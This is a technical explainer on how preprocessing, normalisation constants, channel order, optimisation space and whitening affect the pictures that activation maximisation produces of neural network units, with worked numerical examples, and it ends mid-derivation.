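# How input preprocessing and normalisation affect gradient-based pictures of neural network features

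## How activation maximisation turns a network unit into a picture

Feature visualisation methods make images that show what a part of a trained neural network responds to. The most common, activation maximisation, starts from a meaningless image and changes it step by step along the gradient until a chosen number inside the network becomes large. A researcher then looks at the result and tries to work out what that part of the network detects, such as fur or edges at one angle.

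The same network can produce different pictures depending on how the image is represented during optimisation, preprocessed and displayed. The optimiser often changes Fourier coefficients or some other set of numbers instead of pixels. The network usually receives a copy of the image with shifted and rescaled pixel values, and the software that displays the result may rescale the values again.

An image network takes in an array of numbers, one for each colour of each pixel, and passes it through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and usually passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation for that image. Some papers instead define the activation as the sum before the nonlinear function, including *Visualizing Higher-Layer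 Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009). A convolutional network applies the same weights across the whole image, which gives one activation at every position. The units that share those weights form a channel, and their activations form a map of where in the image the pattern they detect occurs.

The gradient of an activation with respect to the input has one entry for each input number, giving the rate at which the activation changes as that number increases and the others stay fixed. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that, for a class score, pixels with large gradients are those where a small change would most change the prediction. Training uses gradients to adjust the network's weights, but activation maximisation keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image instead.

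Instead of generating a picture, one could search a dataset for the photographs that activate a unit most. But Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) point out in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* that if a bird on a branch activates the unit, one cannot tell from the photograph whether the bird or the branch is responsible.

### The loop

1. Choose an objective, the number to push up. It can be one unit at one position, a whole channel, or the score for a class. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, used the channel objective for most of their pictures. For classes they preferred the raw score to the probability that the network computes from all the scores, since the easiest way to raise a probability is often to push the other classes down.
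2. Start from an image with nothing in it. Erhan and colleagues drew each pixel at random between 0 and 1.
3. Run the image through the network, read the activation, and compute its gradient by backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers.
4. Move the image a small distance along the gradient.
5. Go back to step 3. Erhan and colleagues stopped when the activation had almost ceased to rise. Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps.

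Nguyen and colleagues write the fourth step as

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_t}$$

where $a$ is the activation and $\epsilon$ the step size. The formula has a single symbol for the image. Most working code has three arrays.

### Three spaces

The optimiser holds the image parameters $z$. A function $g$ turns them into the display image $u$, a picture in ordinary RGB values between 0 and 1. The preprocessing map $P$ turns the display image into the model input $x$, and the network computes the activation from that:

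$$z \;\longrightarrow\; u = g(z) \;\longrightarrow\; x = P(u) \;\longrightarrow\; a(x)$$

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, optimised still images against a network that predicts brain activity. Their $z$ is a set of Fourier coefficients, the strengths of wave patterns that add up to an image. Their $g$ adds up the waves, then maps every value into the range 0 to 1 with a sigmoid, the S-shaped function $1/(1+e^{-t})$. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (Miao and Matveev, 2025) provides an example of $P$. Before training a classifier on small colour photographs, Miao and Matveev subtracted 0.5 from each channel and divided by 0.5, which maps pixel values between 0 and 1 to model inputs between −1 and 1.

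To carry a gradient from one space to another one needs the Jacobian, which is a table of slopes. It has a row for each number that comes out of a function and a column for each number that goes in, and each cell holds the rate at which that output changes with that input. If $P$ treats every pixel separately, only the diagonal of its table has entries. If $g$ adds up waves, one coefficient affects every pixel and the table is full. With $J_P$ and $J_g$ for the two tables, the chain rule gives

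$$\nabla_u a = J_P^{\top}\,\nabla_x a, \qquad \nabla_z a = J_g^{\top} J_P^{\top}\,\nabla_x a$$

The gradient $\nabla_x a$ is computed from the network alone and measures how the activation changes with the model input. Multiplying it by $J_P^{\top}$ gives the gradient with respect to the picture, and multiplying that by $J_g^{\top}$ gives the gradient with respect to the numbers the optimiser adjusts. The raised T swaps the matrix's rows and columns, because the calculation now runs from outputs back to inputs. All three are correct gradients of the same activation.

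The network's own gradient has the same build. Erhan and colleagues worked it out for a second-layer unit with weights $v$ that reads a first layer with weight matrix $W$ and sigmoid outputs $s$:

$$\nabla_x a = W^{\top}\,\mathrm{diag}\big(s(1-s)\big)\,v$$

The middle factor is the slope of each sigmoid. When the first-layer units are in the middle of their range, the gradient points roughly towards a weighted sum of their filters, where a unit's filter is the set of weights it applies to its input. A unit that has saturated near 0 or 1 has a slope of almost zero, so its filter contributes almost nothing to the gradient. If $g$ ends in a sigmoid, that sigmoid can also saturate and shrink the gradient passing through it, even though it is outside the network.

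### One pixel, one linear unit

In an example with invented numbers, a unit reads a single grey pixel and has $a = 2x$. $P$ subtracts 0.5 and divides by 0.25, and $g$ is the sigmoid. If the pixel has the display value $u = 0.8$, then $x = 1.2$, $z \approx 1.386$ and $a = 2.4$.

At this pixel value, the gradient of the unit's activation $a$ is different for each of the variables $x$, $u$ and $z$. The gradient with respect to $x$ is 2, the unit's weight. The slope of $P$ is $1/0.25 = 4$, so the gradient with respect to $u$ is $2 \times 4 = 8$. The slope of the sigmoid at this point is $u(1-u) = 0.16$, so the gradient with respect to $z$ is $8 \times 0.16 = 1.28$.

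The effect on the picture depends on the optimiser. Plain gradient ascent multiplies the gradient by a fixed step size and adds the result to the current values, so a larger gradient produces a longer step. A step size that works in one space may therefore be far too big or too small in another.

Olah and colleagues used Adam with a step size of 0.05. Adam keeps running averages of each coordinate's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. As long as a coordinate's gradient stays steady, that coordinate moves by about the step size at each step, regardless of the gradient's size.

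With a step size of 0.01, the first step changes the displayed pixel as follows.

| Space of the step | Gradient | Change in $u$, plain ascent | Change in $u$, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model input $x$ | 2 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| Display image $u$ | 8 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Image parameters $z$ | 1.28 | 0.002 | 0.0016 |

Under plain ascent, a step in $u$ brightens the pixel 16 times as much as a step in $x$. The factor is 4 squared because the slope of $P$ enters twice, once through the gradient and once when the step is converted back into display values. Adam removes the first factor of 4 but not the second, so its ratio is 4. The choice of space still matters under Adam because 0.01 of model input is a different amount of grey from 0.01 of display value.

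All three steps brighten a single pixel. With two pixels of the same weight, the steps can also differ in direction. Suppose one pixel is at $u = 0.5$ and the other at $u = 0.98$. In the display space both gradients are 8, so the two pixels brighten equally. In $z$ the gradients are 2 and about 0.16. Converting the step back to the picture multiplies each change by the sigmoid's slope again, so the first pixel brightens about 160 times as much as the second.

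### Noise and regularisers

If the loop maximises only the activation, it usually produces high-frequency noise, meaning patterns that change sharply from one pixel to the next. Nguyen and colleagues show an image optimised for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an early image classifier. CaffeNet labels the image a bell pepper, but a person cannot recognise anything in it.

Olah and colleagues say they do not fully understand why this happens, but they attribute an important part of it to strided convolutions and pooling. A strided convolution moves its weights across the image in steps of more than one pixel. If the weights span three pixels and the step is two, every second pixel collects gradient from two neighbouring positions and the pixels between them from only one, which produces a checkerboard pattern. Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each small block, and *Deep Inside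 Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) shows that its gradient goes entirely to the location of that value and is zero elsewhere. The loop then adds such gradients to the image thousands of times. Gradient maps of ordinary photographs have a similar problem. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) cites work that attributes their poor performance on convolutional networks to pooling, and its comparison includes FORgrad, a remedy that filters high frequencies out of the gradient.

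A regulariser penalises some images more than others, regardless of how strongly they activate the unit. In the simplest form, the loop maximises $a - \lambda R$, where $R$ is a penalty and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Using squared pixel values as $R$ discourages extreme intensities. Using total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, reduces noise, though Olah and colleagues warn that penalties on high frequencies also discourage real edges. Other regularisers change the image directly instead of using a formula for $R$. For example, the loop can blur the image slightly at every step, or shift and rotate it at random so that only patterns that still activate the unit after small movements can build up.

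The strongest kind of prior is a second network that has learned to generate realistic images. In Nguyen and colleagues' version, the image is $g(z)$, where $g$ is the generator and $z$ is a code of 4,096 numbers. The images look much more like photographs, but it is hard to tell what came from the network under study and what came from the generator.

Even without noise, the input's size must be limited. The unit $a = 2x$ has no maximum, because a larger $x$ always gives a larger activation. Erhan and colleagues therefore rescaled the image to a fixed norm (the square root of its summed squared values) after each step. For a first-layer unit, the image of fixed norm that gives the largest activation is the unit's filter, up to scale.

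A penalty is also defined in one of the three spaces. In the one-pixel example, a penalty on $x^2$ pulls the pixel towards $x = 0$, which is mid-grey on the screen, and a penalty on $u^2$ pulls it towards black. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) describes activation maximisation with one penalty on Fourier coefficients and another on pixel values. The pixel penalty is included to promote dark backgrounds, so a dark background in those pictures is weak evidence about the network.

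### Origin and present use

Erhan and colleagues introduced activation maximisation in a June 2009 technical report. They used small images: handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels and whitened patches of natural photographs of 12 × 12 pixels. They ran the method from nine random starts for each unit and were surprised that most runs ended in roughly the same pattern. This was no longer true when they used 20 × 20 patches.

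Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a convolutional network trained on 1.2 million photographs in a thousand classes. They started from an all-zero image, maximised a class score minus a penalty on squared pixel values, and added the mean training image to the result. The network had been trained on images with that mean subtracted, so adding it back inverted $P$. The penalty therefore pulled the finished picture towards the mean image rather than black.

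Activation maximisation is widely used in 2025 and 2026, and its faults are well known. Much of this use is in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network through its internal parts. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) explains that other methods find where information travels in a network, while feature visualisation gives an idea of what that information is. The target is now often something other than a unit, such as a feature from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of numbers, few of which are active at once. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies "coordinated activation maximization" to features that occur across several vision models.

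Large recent networks are harder to visualise. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents MACO as a way to extend feature visualisation to large convolutional networks and vision transformers. MACO fixes the strength of each frequency in the image. Görgün and colleagues tried it on such networks, still got repetitive patterns, and proposed matching the statistics of real images instead of maximising an activation. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, also object that optimised images can activate a feature strongly yet be far from any natural image. They use a diffusion model, which builds an image by removing noise in stages, to sample natural-looking images that tend to activate the feature.

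Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Visual Landscape*, replace the per-image loop with a method that moves an image's code towards one of two preset centres, one for high activation and one for low. Their method was better than an earlier one at lowering the predicted activity of brain regions. Results for raising it were mixed, and the earlier method did better for the fusiform face area, a region that responds to faces.

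In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) optimised pictures for the classes of a tissue classifier and asked four pathologists to name the tissue. The pathologists' agreement was 0.75 on real scans and 0.31 on the optimised pictures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. These scores don't show whether the drop came from what the network learned or from how the pictures were made.

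Bladon and Bent's brain pictures give a cleaner comparison. Their best greyscale image for the fusiform face area reached a predicted activation of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 for a portrait photograph, though this ratio is rough because it uses only one photograph. They then let the optimiser use colour, with the same network and objective. The activation rose only slightly, to 0.343, but a pink and teal high-frequency texture, absent from the greyscale image, now overlaid the face.

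## Channel means, standard deviations, value ranges and colour order

In most image networks the preprocessing map $P$ is one subtraction and one division per colour. Channel normalisation takes the display value $u_c$ of a pixel in channel $c$ (red, green or blue), subtracts a fixed mean $\mu_c$ and divides by a fixed standard deviation $\sigma_c$:

$$x_c = \frac{u_c - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* gives the normalisation constants for torchvision, PyTorch's library of image models. The means are 0.485 for red, 0.456 for green and 0.406 for blue, and the standard deviations are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation changes each channel's range from 0 to 1 into about −2.12 to 2.25 for red, −2.04 to 2.43 for green and −1.80 to 2.64 for blue.

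The constants come from ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs on which most of these networks trained. According to PyTorch, the original calculation was roughly to take the mean and standard deviation of each image in a subset, then average both over the images. Nobody can repeat it exactly, because the developers lost track of which subset they used. The constants give the training set only approximately unit variance, although a reply in *Question about inception v3 model*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, omits this qualification. An average of per-image standard deviations leaves out the differences between dark and bright photographs, so it is smaller than the standard deviation of all the pixels pooled together.

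That inaccuracy does no harm, because the network learned its weights with these constants. For the same reason, the right constants for a network are the ones it was trained with, whatever images a researcher later feeds in. In another forum thread, *Torchvision transforms nomalize value selection*, a user wanted to run an ImageNet network on frames from Kinetics, a video dataset for which torchvision's script uses a red mean of 0.432. A reply guessed that the script's values came from Kinetics, while the network had learned from ImageNet images with the usual values. If so, a researcher visualising that network should use the ImageNet values.

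### Other conventions

Networks from other sources need other ranges. TensorFlow's *imagenet_utils.py* has modes for three conventions, one of which is torchvision's. Another divides pixel values between 0 and 255 by 127.5 and subtracts 1, which gives a range from −1 to 1. The default mode is named after Caffe, an older deep-learning framework. It puts the channels in the order blue, green, red and subtracts their means, 103.939, 116.779 and 123.68, without rescaling. Divided by 255, those means are 0.408, 0.458 and 0.485, so Caffe and torchvision subtract almost the same colour but leave the result on very different scales.

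CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, has its own means and standard deviations, which OpenCLIP's *Image preprocessing* lists next to the ImageNet ones. For SigLIP, a related family, it lists a mean and standard deviation of 0.5 in every channel, which again produces values from −1 to 1. InceptionV1, the Google network used in many well-known feature visualisations, takes values from −117 to 138. Lucent, a feature visualisation library for PyTorch, has a function that converts display values to that range.

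| Convention | Model input | Range | Display colour at $x = 0$ (red, green, blue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| torchvision | $(u-\mu)/\sigma$ | red −2.12 to 2.25, green −2.04 to 2.43, blue −1.80 to 2.64 | 0.485, 0.456, 0.406 |
| CLIP | $(u-\mu)/\sigma$ | red −1.79 to 1.93, green −1.75 to 2.07, blue −1.48 to 2.15 | 0.481, 0.458, 0.408 |
| SigLIP | $2u-1$ | −1 to 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| InceptionV1 | $255u-117$ | −117 to 138 | 0.459, 0.459, 0.459 |
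| Caffe | $255u-\mu$, blue first | blue −103.9 to 151.1, green −116.8 to 138.2, red −123.7 to 131.3 | 0.485, 0.458, 0.408 |

Models with the same architecture can expect different input ranges. torchvision's pretrained InceptionV1, listed under its other name, GoogLeNet, contains an extra conversion step. According to the thread on Inception v3, a later network in the same series, such a step exists because Google's weights need inputs between −1 and 1, but torchvision's users supply images normalised with the ImageNet constants. Code inside the model therefore undoes the ImageNet normalisation and applies Google's. For the red channel, the two operations together convert an input $x$ to $0.458x - 0.03$.

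So the boundary between preprocessing and network is partly a matter of packaging. One could even fold the normalisation into the first layer. If that layer computes $Wx + b$, then

$$W\,\frac{u-\mu}{\sigma} + b \;=\; \frac{W}{\sigma}\,u + \Big(b - \frac{W\mu}{\sigma}\Big)$$

A network with the weights and bias on the right takes the display image directly and gives the same activation as the original network for every picture, except near the borders if the layer pads the image with zeros. But its gradient with respect to its input is $1/\sigma$ times as large. The phrase "the gradient with respect to the input" is therefore ambiguous unless the paper specifies which array was the input.

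### How far one step moves the picture

The mean has no effect on the gradient, because subtracting a constant doesn't change any slope. The standard deviation $\sigma_c$ does affect it. A step of plain gradient ascent on the display image $u$ changes the picture by $\eta g_c/\sigma_c$, and a step on the model input $x$ changes it by $\eta\sigma_c g_c$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_c$ is the gradient of the activation with respect to $x$ in channel $c$. At the same learning rate, a step on $u$ therefore moves the picture $1/\sigma_c^2$ times as far as a step on $x$, with the standard deviation squared as in the one-pixel example. With the torchvision constants, this factor is 19.1 for red, 19.9 for green and 19.8 for blue. It is 13 to 15 for CLIP and 4 for a model with inputs from −1 to 1. For InceptionV1, where one unit of $u$ is 255 units of $x$, it is 65,025.

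A learning rate copied from a paper is therefore useless unless the reader knows which input space it applies to. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) used learning rates of 11, 6 and 1 in successive phases of one of its methods. The network was CaffeNet, whose inputs span 255 units. On a display image with values between 0 and 1, the same rates would push every pixel to its limit almost immediately.

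If the channel standard deviations all equalled $\sigma$, plain ascent on $x$ at $1/\sigma^2$ times the learning rate would produce the same sequence of pictures as plain ascent on $u$. When the standard deviations differ, no single rate can make the two match, so the choice between $u$ and $x$ affects the picture's colours.

Suppose the gradient $g$ is the same in all three channels. The table gives the change in the displayed picture as a ratio of red to green to blue, first for torchvision's standard deviations and then for an invented set of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10.

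| Step | torchvision | Invented set |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ascent on $u$ | 1 : 1.02 : 1.02 | 1 : 1.5 : 3 |
| Plain ascent on $x$ | 1 : 0.98 : 0.98 | 1 : 0.67 : 0.33 |
| Adam on $u$ | 1 : 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 : 1 |
| Adam on $x$ | 1 : 0.98 : 0.98 | 1 : 0.67 : 0.33 |

With torchvision's constants, the channels differ by about 2%, which is too little to notice. With the invented constants, the same unit acquires a blue cast when the optimiser changes $u$ and an orange cast when it changes $x$, and neither cast is a property of the unit. CLIP's constants are a little less even than torchvision's, but the factor $1/\sigma^2$ still varies by only 11% between its channels. The three channels of a photograph also tend to rise and fall together, which separate constants for each channel can't take into account, and this is a much larger source of odd colours.

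Adam cancels the rescaling of the gradient, apart from the effect of a tiny constant in its denominator, so Adam on $u$ produces no colour cast even with the invented constants. Adam on $x$ changes every channel of the model input by the same amount, and the conversion to display values then multiplies each channel's change by a different standard deviation.

The effective size of Adam's steps also still depends on the space. With Olah and colleagues' step size of 0.05, a pixel of $u$ can go from black to white in 20 steps. The same change takes 87 steps for the red channel in torchvision's model input and 5,100 steps in InceptionV1's, about twice as many as Olah and colleagues ran. A researcher who optimised InceptionV1's input directly with that step size would get a pale, grey picture and might wrongly attribute this to the unit.

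### What zero looks like

The mean matters wherever a method treats zero as special, because zero in the model input represents the mean colour, whereas zero in the display image is black. With torchvision's constants, the mean colour is a slightly brownish mid-grey.

The starting picture depends on whether the loop optimises the normalised input $x$ or the pixel values $u$. If the array is $x$, filling it with zeros and a little noise gives a nearly uniform grey. If it is $u$, the loop starts from black, and half of the noise is below zero and can't be displayed. The starting picture doesn't affect the gradient for a linear unit, but it does for a unit deeper in the network, because it determines which of the units in between are active and so pass any gradient back.

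Simonyan and colleagues' zero image was a grey starting image, and they added the mean image back afterwards. Without that step, the result would have been hard to display, because a zero-centred image has negative values wherever it is darker than the mean. A program that clipped these values to zero would have turned all the darker regions black. CADL, a library of teaching code, does the same for an Inception network. It subtracts 117 before running the network, then adds 117 back and clips the result to 0–255 for display.

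Penalties on squared values also depend on where zero is. For example, if a linear unit reads one red pixel with normalised value $x$ and weight $w$, maximising $wx - x^2$ gives $x = w/2$, which is displayed as $0.485 + 0.1145w$. Penalising the display value $u$ instead, with $u^2/\sigma^2$ to keep the same strength, gives $u = 0.1145w$.

| Weight $w$ | Displayed red, penalty on $x$ | Displayed red, penalty on $u$ |
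|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.714 | 0.229 |
| 0 | 0.485 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.256 | −0.229, shown as 0 |

The penalty on $x$ gives the three weights three different shades, but the penalty on $u$ makes a pixel that has no effect on the unit as black as one that lowers the unit's activation. Someone looking at the second picture can't tell whether the unit responds to a dark surround or ignores the surround. The penalty on $x$ has a milder version of this problem, since a mid-grey area could reflect a real preference for mid-grey. In most natural scenes, though, mid-grey is easier to recognise as "no information" than black is.

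Nguyen and colleagues complained that in earlier methods the background colours hardly changed from one class to the next. Simonyan and colleagues' penalty on $x$ helps to explain this, because it pulled every class towards the same mean image. Nguyen and colleagues found that a norm penalty suppresses extreme colour values but doesn't make the overall distribution of colours more realistic, so they changed the image from which the optimisation starts.

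For each class, Nguyen and colleagues grouped the roughly 1,300 training photographs into ten clusters according to the network's activations in a late layer. They averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster and started activation maximisation from that blurred average. Averaging 15 photographs worked better than using 1, 50, 100 or 200. For the class "milk can", one average contained a blurry brown surface, which the optimiser turned into a can standing on a table. Without the mean start, the same method had drawn a can with no relevant setting. Across classes, the colours looked more natural, and one could see when a scene was under water or beneath a clear sky, though Nguyen and colleagues acknowledged that this judgement was subjective.

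The better colours came partly from the photographs. Starting from a mean image of red peppers tends to produce a red pepper, and starting from one of green peppers tends to produce a green pepper. The pictures show that both colours activate the "bell pepper" unit, but not which activates it more strongly. The starting image doesn't always have this much influence. For one hidden-layer unit, Nguyen and colleagues started from averages of human faces and of cars, and the optimiser kept producing something like a turtle with goggles, so that result probably owes little to the start. Telling how much the start influenced a picture requires comparing results from several mean images.

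### Wrong value ranges

The import guide for Lucid, a feature visualisation library for TensorFlow, calls a wrong value range "the single most common cause of feature visualization bugs". The code still produces a picture and gives no error message, but the model receives values in a range it was not trained on. Lucid can often infer the name and shape of a new model's input, but the user has to supply the range. Lucid's *Failure Modes* adds that the correct range is often undocumented. These statements reflect the maintainers' experience, not a count of bugs, and the guide dates from about 2019. Models still use different ranges, as the constants for CLIP and SigLIP show.

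The size of such an error is easy to calculate by applying the inverse of the correct preprocessing to the values the network actually receives. This gives the picture that would have produced those values in normal use.

Suppose that someone feeds InceptionV1 display values between 0 and 1 without converting them. The correct preprocessing is $x = 255u - 117$, so the equivalent picture is

$$u' = \frac{u + 117}{255}$$

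which runs from 0.459 to 0.463. This is an almost uniform grey with 1/255, or 0.4%, of the normal contrast. In an ordinary image file, the whole range from black to white would be the difference between grey level 117 and grey level 118.

Over so narrow a range, the activation is close to a linear function of the pixels, $a(u) \approx a_0 + g \cdot u$, where $g$ is the gradient at a plain grey field. If the program keeps pixels between 0 and 1, this function is largest when each pixel is 1 where its gradient is positive and 0 where it is negative. A long enough run without other regularisers would therefore approach a map of the gradient's signs in fully saturated colours. The researcher would still see a vivid picture, and might well attribute its messiness to the usual high-frequency noise of activation maximisation.

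A less drastic error occurs when someone skips the normalisation for a torchvision model. The model then takes $u$ as if it were already normalised, and the equivalent picture in the red channel is

$$u' = 0.485 + 0.229\,u$$

Black on the screen reaches the network as the mean colour, and white as a light grey with values of 0.714, 0.680 and 0.631. The displayed picture has about 4.4 times (1/0.229) the contrast that the network received. Nothing darker than the mean colour can reach the network. If a unit detects dark pupils or black stripes, the optimiser can produce only mid-grey against light grey for it, which the screen shows as black against white.

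A user of PyTorch's forum accidentally measured what this error does to an ordinary photograph. The user had noticed the conversion step inside torchvision's GoogLeNet and didn't know whether to normalise images as well. In the thread *Correct pre-processing for pretrained GoogLeNet*, they reported the network's top prediction for one picture of a dog under six variants of preprocessing. The correct variant is to normalise and leave the internal step on. Another user, who had tested the network on ImageNet, wrote that both steps seemed necessary for the published accuracy. To these results, the table adds the red-channel contrast that each variant implies, relative to the correct one. Where there are two confidences, the first is for the user's hand-written normalisation and the second for the pipeline in PyTorch's documentation.

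| Normalised by the user | Internal step | Contrast received | Confidence in "Samoyed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | on | 1 | 97.4%, 91.3% |
| no | on | 0.23 | 97.3% |
| no | off | 0.5 | 96.4% |
| yes | off | 2.2 | 84.0%, 34.0% |

Every variant gave the right breed. The second row is exactly the missing normalisation, $0.485 + 0.229u$, and it lowered the network's score for the breed by a tenth of a percentage point. For this photograph, too much contrast lowered the score more than too little. The two versions of the user's normalisation gave different results with the same constants, so the pipelines must have differed in some other way too. The test shows that a network can label an image correctly when the input range is wrong, but one easy photograph can't show how these errors affect accuracy in general.

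Libraries reduce the risk for the models they are designed to support. Lucent applies torchvision's normalisation before the network runs, unless the user supplies another function, and returns pictures with values between 0 and 1. With this default, CLIP would receive 17 to 23% too much contrast, depending on the channel, an error that is easy to miss. A model that expects inputs from −1 to 1 would receive about 2.2 times the correct contrast, as shown in the last row of the table. The original InceptionV1 would receive only 1.7 to 1.8% of the correct contrast, so the user has to choose Lucent's special function for that network.

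Another fault, leaving batch normalisation layers in training mode, can hide a wrong value range. These layers, which many networks contain, rescale the activations of each channel. They normally use fixed numbers from training, but in training mode they use the mean and standard deviation of the current batch of images. If such a layer directly follows the first convolution, it undoes almost any error of contrast. An input with 0.4% of the normal contrast produces first-layer sums that vary 0.4% as much as they should, and dividing them by their own standard deviation restores their usual size. Lucid lists batch normalisation in training mode as a separate check, and in PyTorch the programmer has to switch to evaluation mode explicitly. Fixing this setting before the range may make the picture worse, because the range error then has its full effect.

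### Swapped red and blue

Channel order also varies between programs. Models in the Caffe convention take blue first, while torchvision's take red first. OpenCV, a widely used library for reading image files, outputs blue first. In the forum thread *Input format for pretrained torchvision models*, a user asked which order torchvision's models needed, citing OpenCV as the reason for being unsure. The code in the GoogLeNet thread reads its photograph with OpenCV and converts it to red-first order in the same line.

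Swapping the red and blue channels of photographs gives the network blue flames and orange skies, which should lower its accuracy. In activation maximisation, the swap changes the picture's colours but not the activation it reaches. Let $S$ be the operation that exchanges red and blue. The correct program maximises $a(P(u))$, and the faulty one maximises $a(P(Su))$. If $u^*$ is the best picture for the first, then $Su^*$ is the best picture for the second, and both reach the same activation. Penalties on squared values or on differences between neighbouring pixels don't change this, because they treat the channels alike. A unit that responds to flames therefore looks to the researcher like one that responds to something blue.

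Swapping the red and blue channels doesn't change colours with equal amounts of red and blue, such as greys, pure greens and magenta. Yellow turns into cyan, and a light sky blue with values of 0.5, 0.7 and 1 turns into peach. A picture of grass looks right either way. A viewer would probably notice the swap in a picture of a class such as "fire engine", but nobody knows what colour to expect for a hidden unit that responds to a coloured texture.

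If a program subtracts a Caffe model's channel means in red-first order and then doesn't reverse the channels, the network receives the image with red and blue swapped. One of these channels is also too dark by 19.7 grey levels, about 8% of the full range, and the other is too bright by the same amount. The optimiser can compensate for most of this error too, until a pixel reaches black or white.

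Some networks give pictures with unreliable colours even when the colour order is right. According to a warning in Lucid, models are quite often trained with extreme random hue rotations. This training pushes a network to respond the same way to a red object and a blue one, so the colour in the picture may depend mostly on the starting image and the optimiser.

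## Whitened inputs and the direction of steepest ascent

Channel normalisation rescales each colour separately, so it doesn't change the correlations between pixels. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so if one is brighter than average, the next usually is too. Some networks receive whitened images, in which preprocessing has removed these correlations. For these networks, a researcher can draw even the simplest unit in three correct ways that look very different.

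### Covariance and ZCA whitening

The covariance of two pixels is the average, over a dataset, of the product of their deviations from their means. It is positive if the two pixels tend to be above or below their means together. A pixel's covariance with itself is its variance. Dividing a covariance by both pixels' standard deviations gives their correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. The covariance matrix $C$ holds the covariance of every pair. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so $C$ has 3,072 rows and columns for images of that size.

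Whitening subtracts the mean image $\mu$ and multiplies the result by a matrix that makes the components uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. Infinitely many matrices do this, as Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, point out, because white data stay white under any rotation. ZCA whitening uses the inverse square root of the covariance matrix:

$$x = C^{-1/2}(u-\mu)$$

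To compute $C^{-1/2}$, one finds the eigenvectors of $C$. Each eigenvector is a combination of pixel changes, and its eigenvalue is the variance of the data along that combination. ZCA expresses the image as a mixture of eigenvectors, divides the strength of each by the square root of its eigenvalue, and adds the eigenvectors back together. PCA whitening leaves out this last step, so it produces a list of strengths instead of a picture. Kessy and colleagues prove that, of all whitening methods, ZCA gives the smallest total squared distance between the original and whitened data. This fits an observation in *Improving STDP-based Visual Feature Learning with Whitening* (2020) that people can still recognise ZCA-whitened images but not PCA-whitened ones.

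In photographs, smooth variations in brightness have large eigenvalues and fine detail has small ones, so whitening weakens the smooth variations and strengthens the detail. In *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, Bell and Sejnowski (1997) computed the ZCA matrix for small patches of natural scenes. Each whitened pixel was the original pixel minus a weighted sum of the surrounding pixels.

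Two pixels are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that both have a variance of 1 and that their correlation is 0.9. One eigenvector is (1, 1), a change that both pixels share, with an eigenvalue of 1.9. The other is (1, −1), a difference between them, with an eigenvalue of 0.1. Whitening multiplies the shared change by $1/\sqrt{1.9} \approx 0.73$ and the difference by $1/\sqrt{0.1} \approx 3.16$. Written as matrices, whitening and its inverse are

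$$C^{-1/2} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1.94 & -1.22 \\ -1.22 & 1.94 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{1/2} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.85 & 0.53 \\ 0.53 & 0.85 \end{pmatrix}$$

### Three pictures of one unit

A linear unit with weights $w$ computes $a = w^{\top}x + b$ from the whitened input $x$. The simplest picture of the unit is the array of weights $w$, which is also the gradient of $a$ with respect to $x$.

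The pixel gradient is the gradient with respect to the display image $u$. The Jacobian of ZCA whitening is $C^{-1/2}$, which is symmetric, so the pixel gradient is $C^{-1/2}w$.

A researcher may also take a step in the whitened space and map it back to the picture. Plain gradient ascent on $x$ adds $\eta w$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Undoing the whitening gives $u = \mu + C^{1/2}x$, so the picture changes by $\eta\,C^{1/2}w$.

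If the unit's weights are $w = (1, 0)$, the two-pixel example gives:

- weights: (1, 0), a single bright dot
- pixel gradient: about (1.94, −1.22), a bright pixel beside a dark one, which looks like an edge
- mapped-back step: about (0.85, 0.53), two bright pixels of different strength, which look like a blob

The same thing happens on a larger photograph for a unit with one non-zero weight. Because nearby pixels are positively correlated, the unit's pixel gradient is a sharp point with a surround of the opposite sign, while its mapped-back step is a soft spot. The choice of space therefore changes the sign of some pixels, whereas with channel normalisation it changed the balance between colours by about 2%.

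### Steepest ascent depends on how one measures distance

People often describe the gradient as the direction in which a function rises fastest. This is only true for one way of measuring the length of a step. Let $g$ be the pixel gradient and $\delta$ a small change to the picture, and measure length with a matrix $M$, which must be symmetric and give every non-zero change a positive length:

$$\text{length}^2 = \delta^{\top} M \delta$$

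The change in activation is approximately $g^{\top}\delta$. To find the best step of length $r$, one maximises this subject to $\delta^{\top}M\delta = r^2$. With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint, the derivative must be zero:

$$g - 2\lambda M\delta = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \delta = r\,\frac{M^{-1}g}{\sqrt{g^{\top}M^{-1}g}}$$

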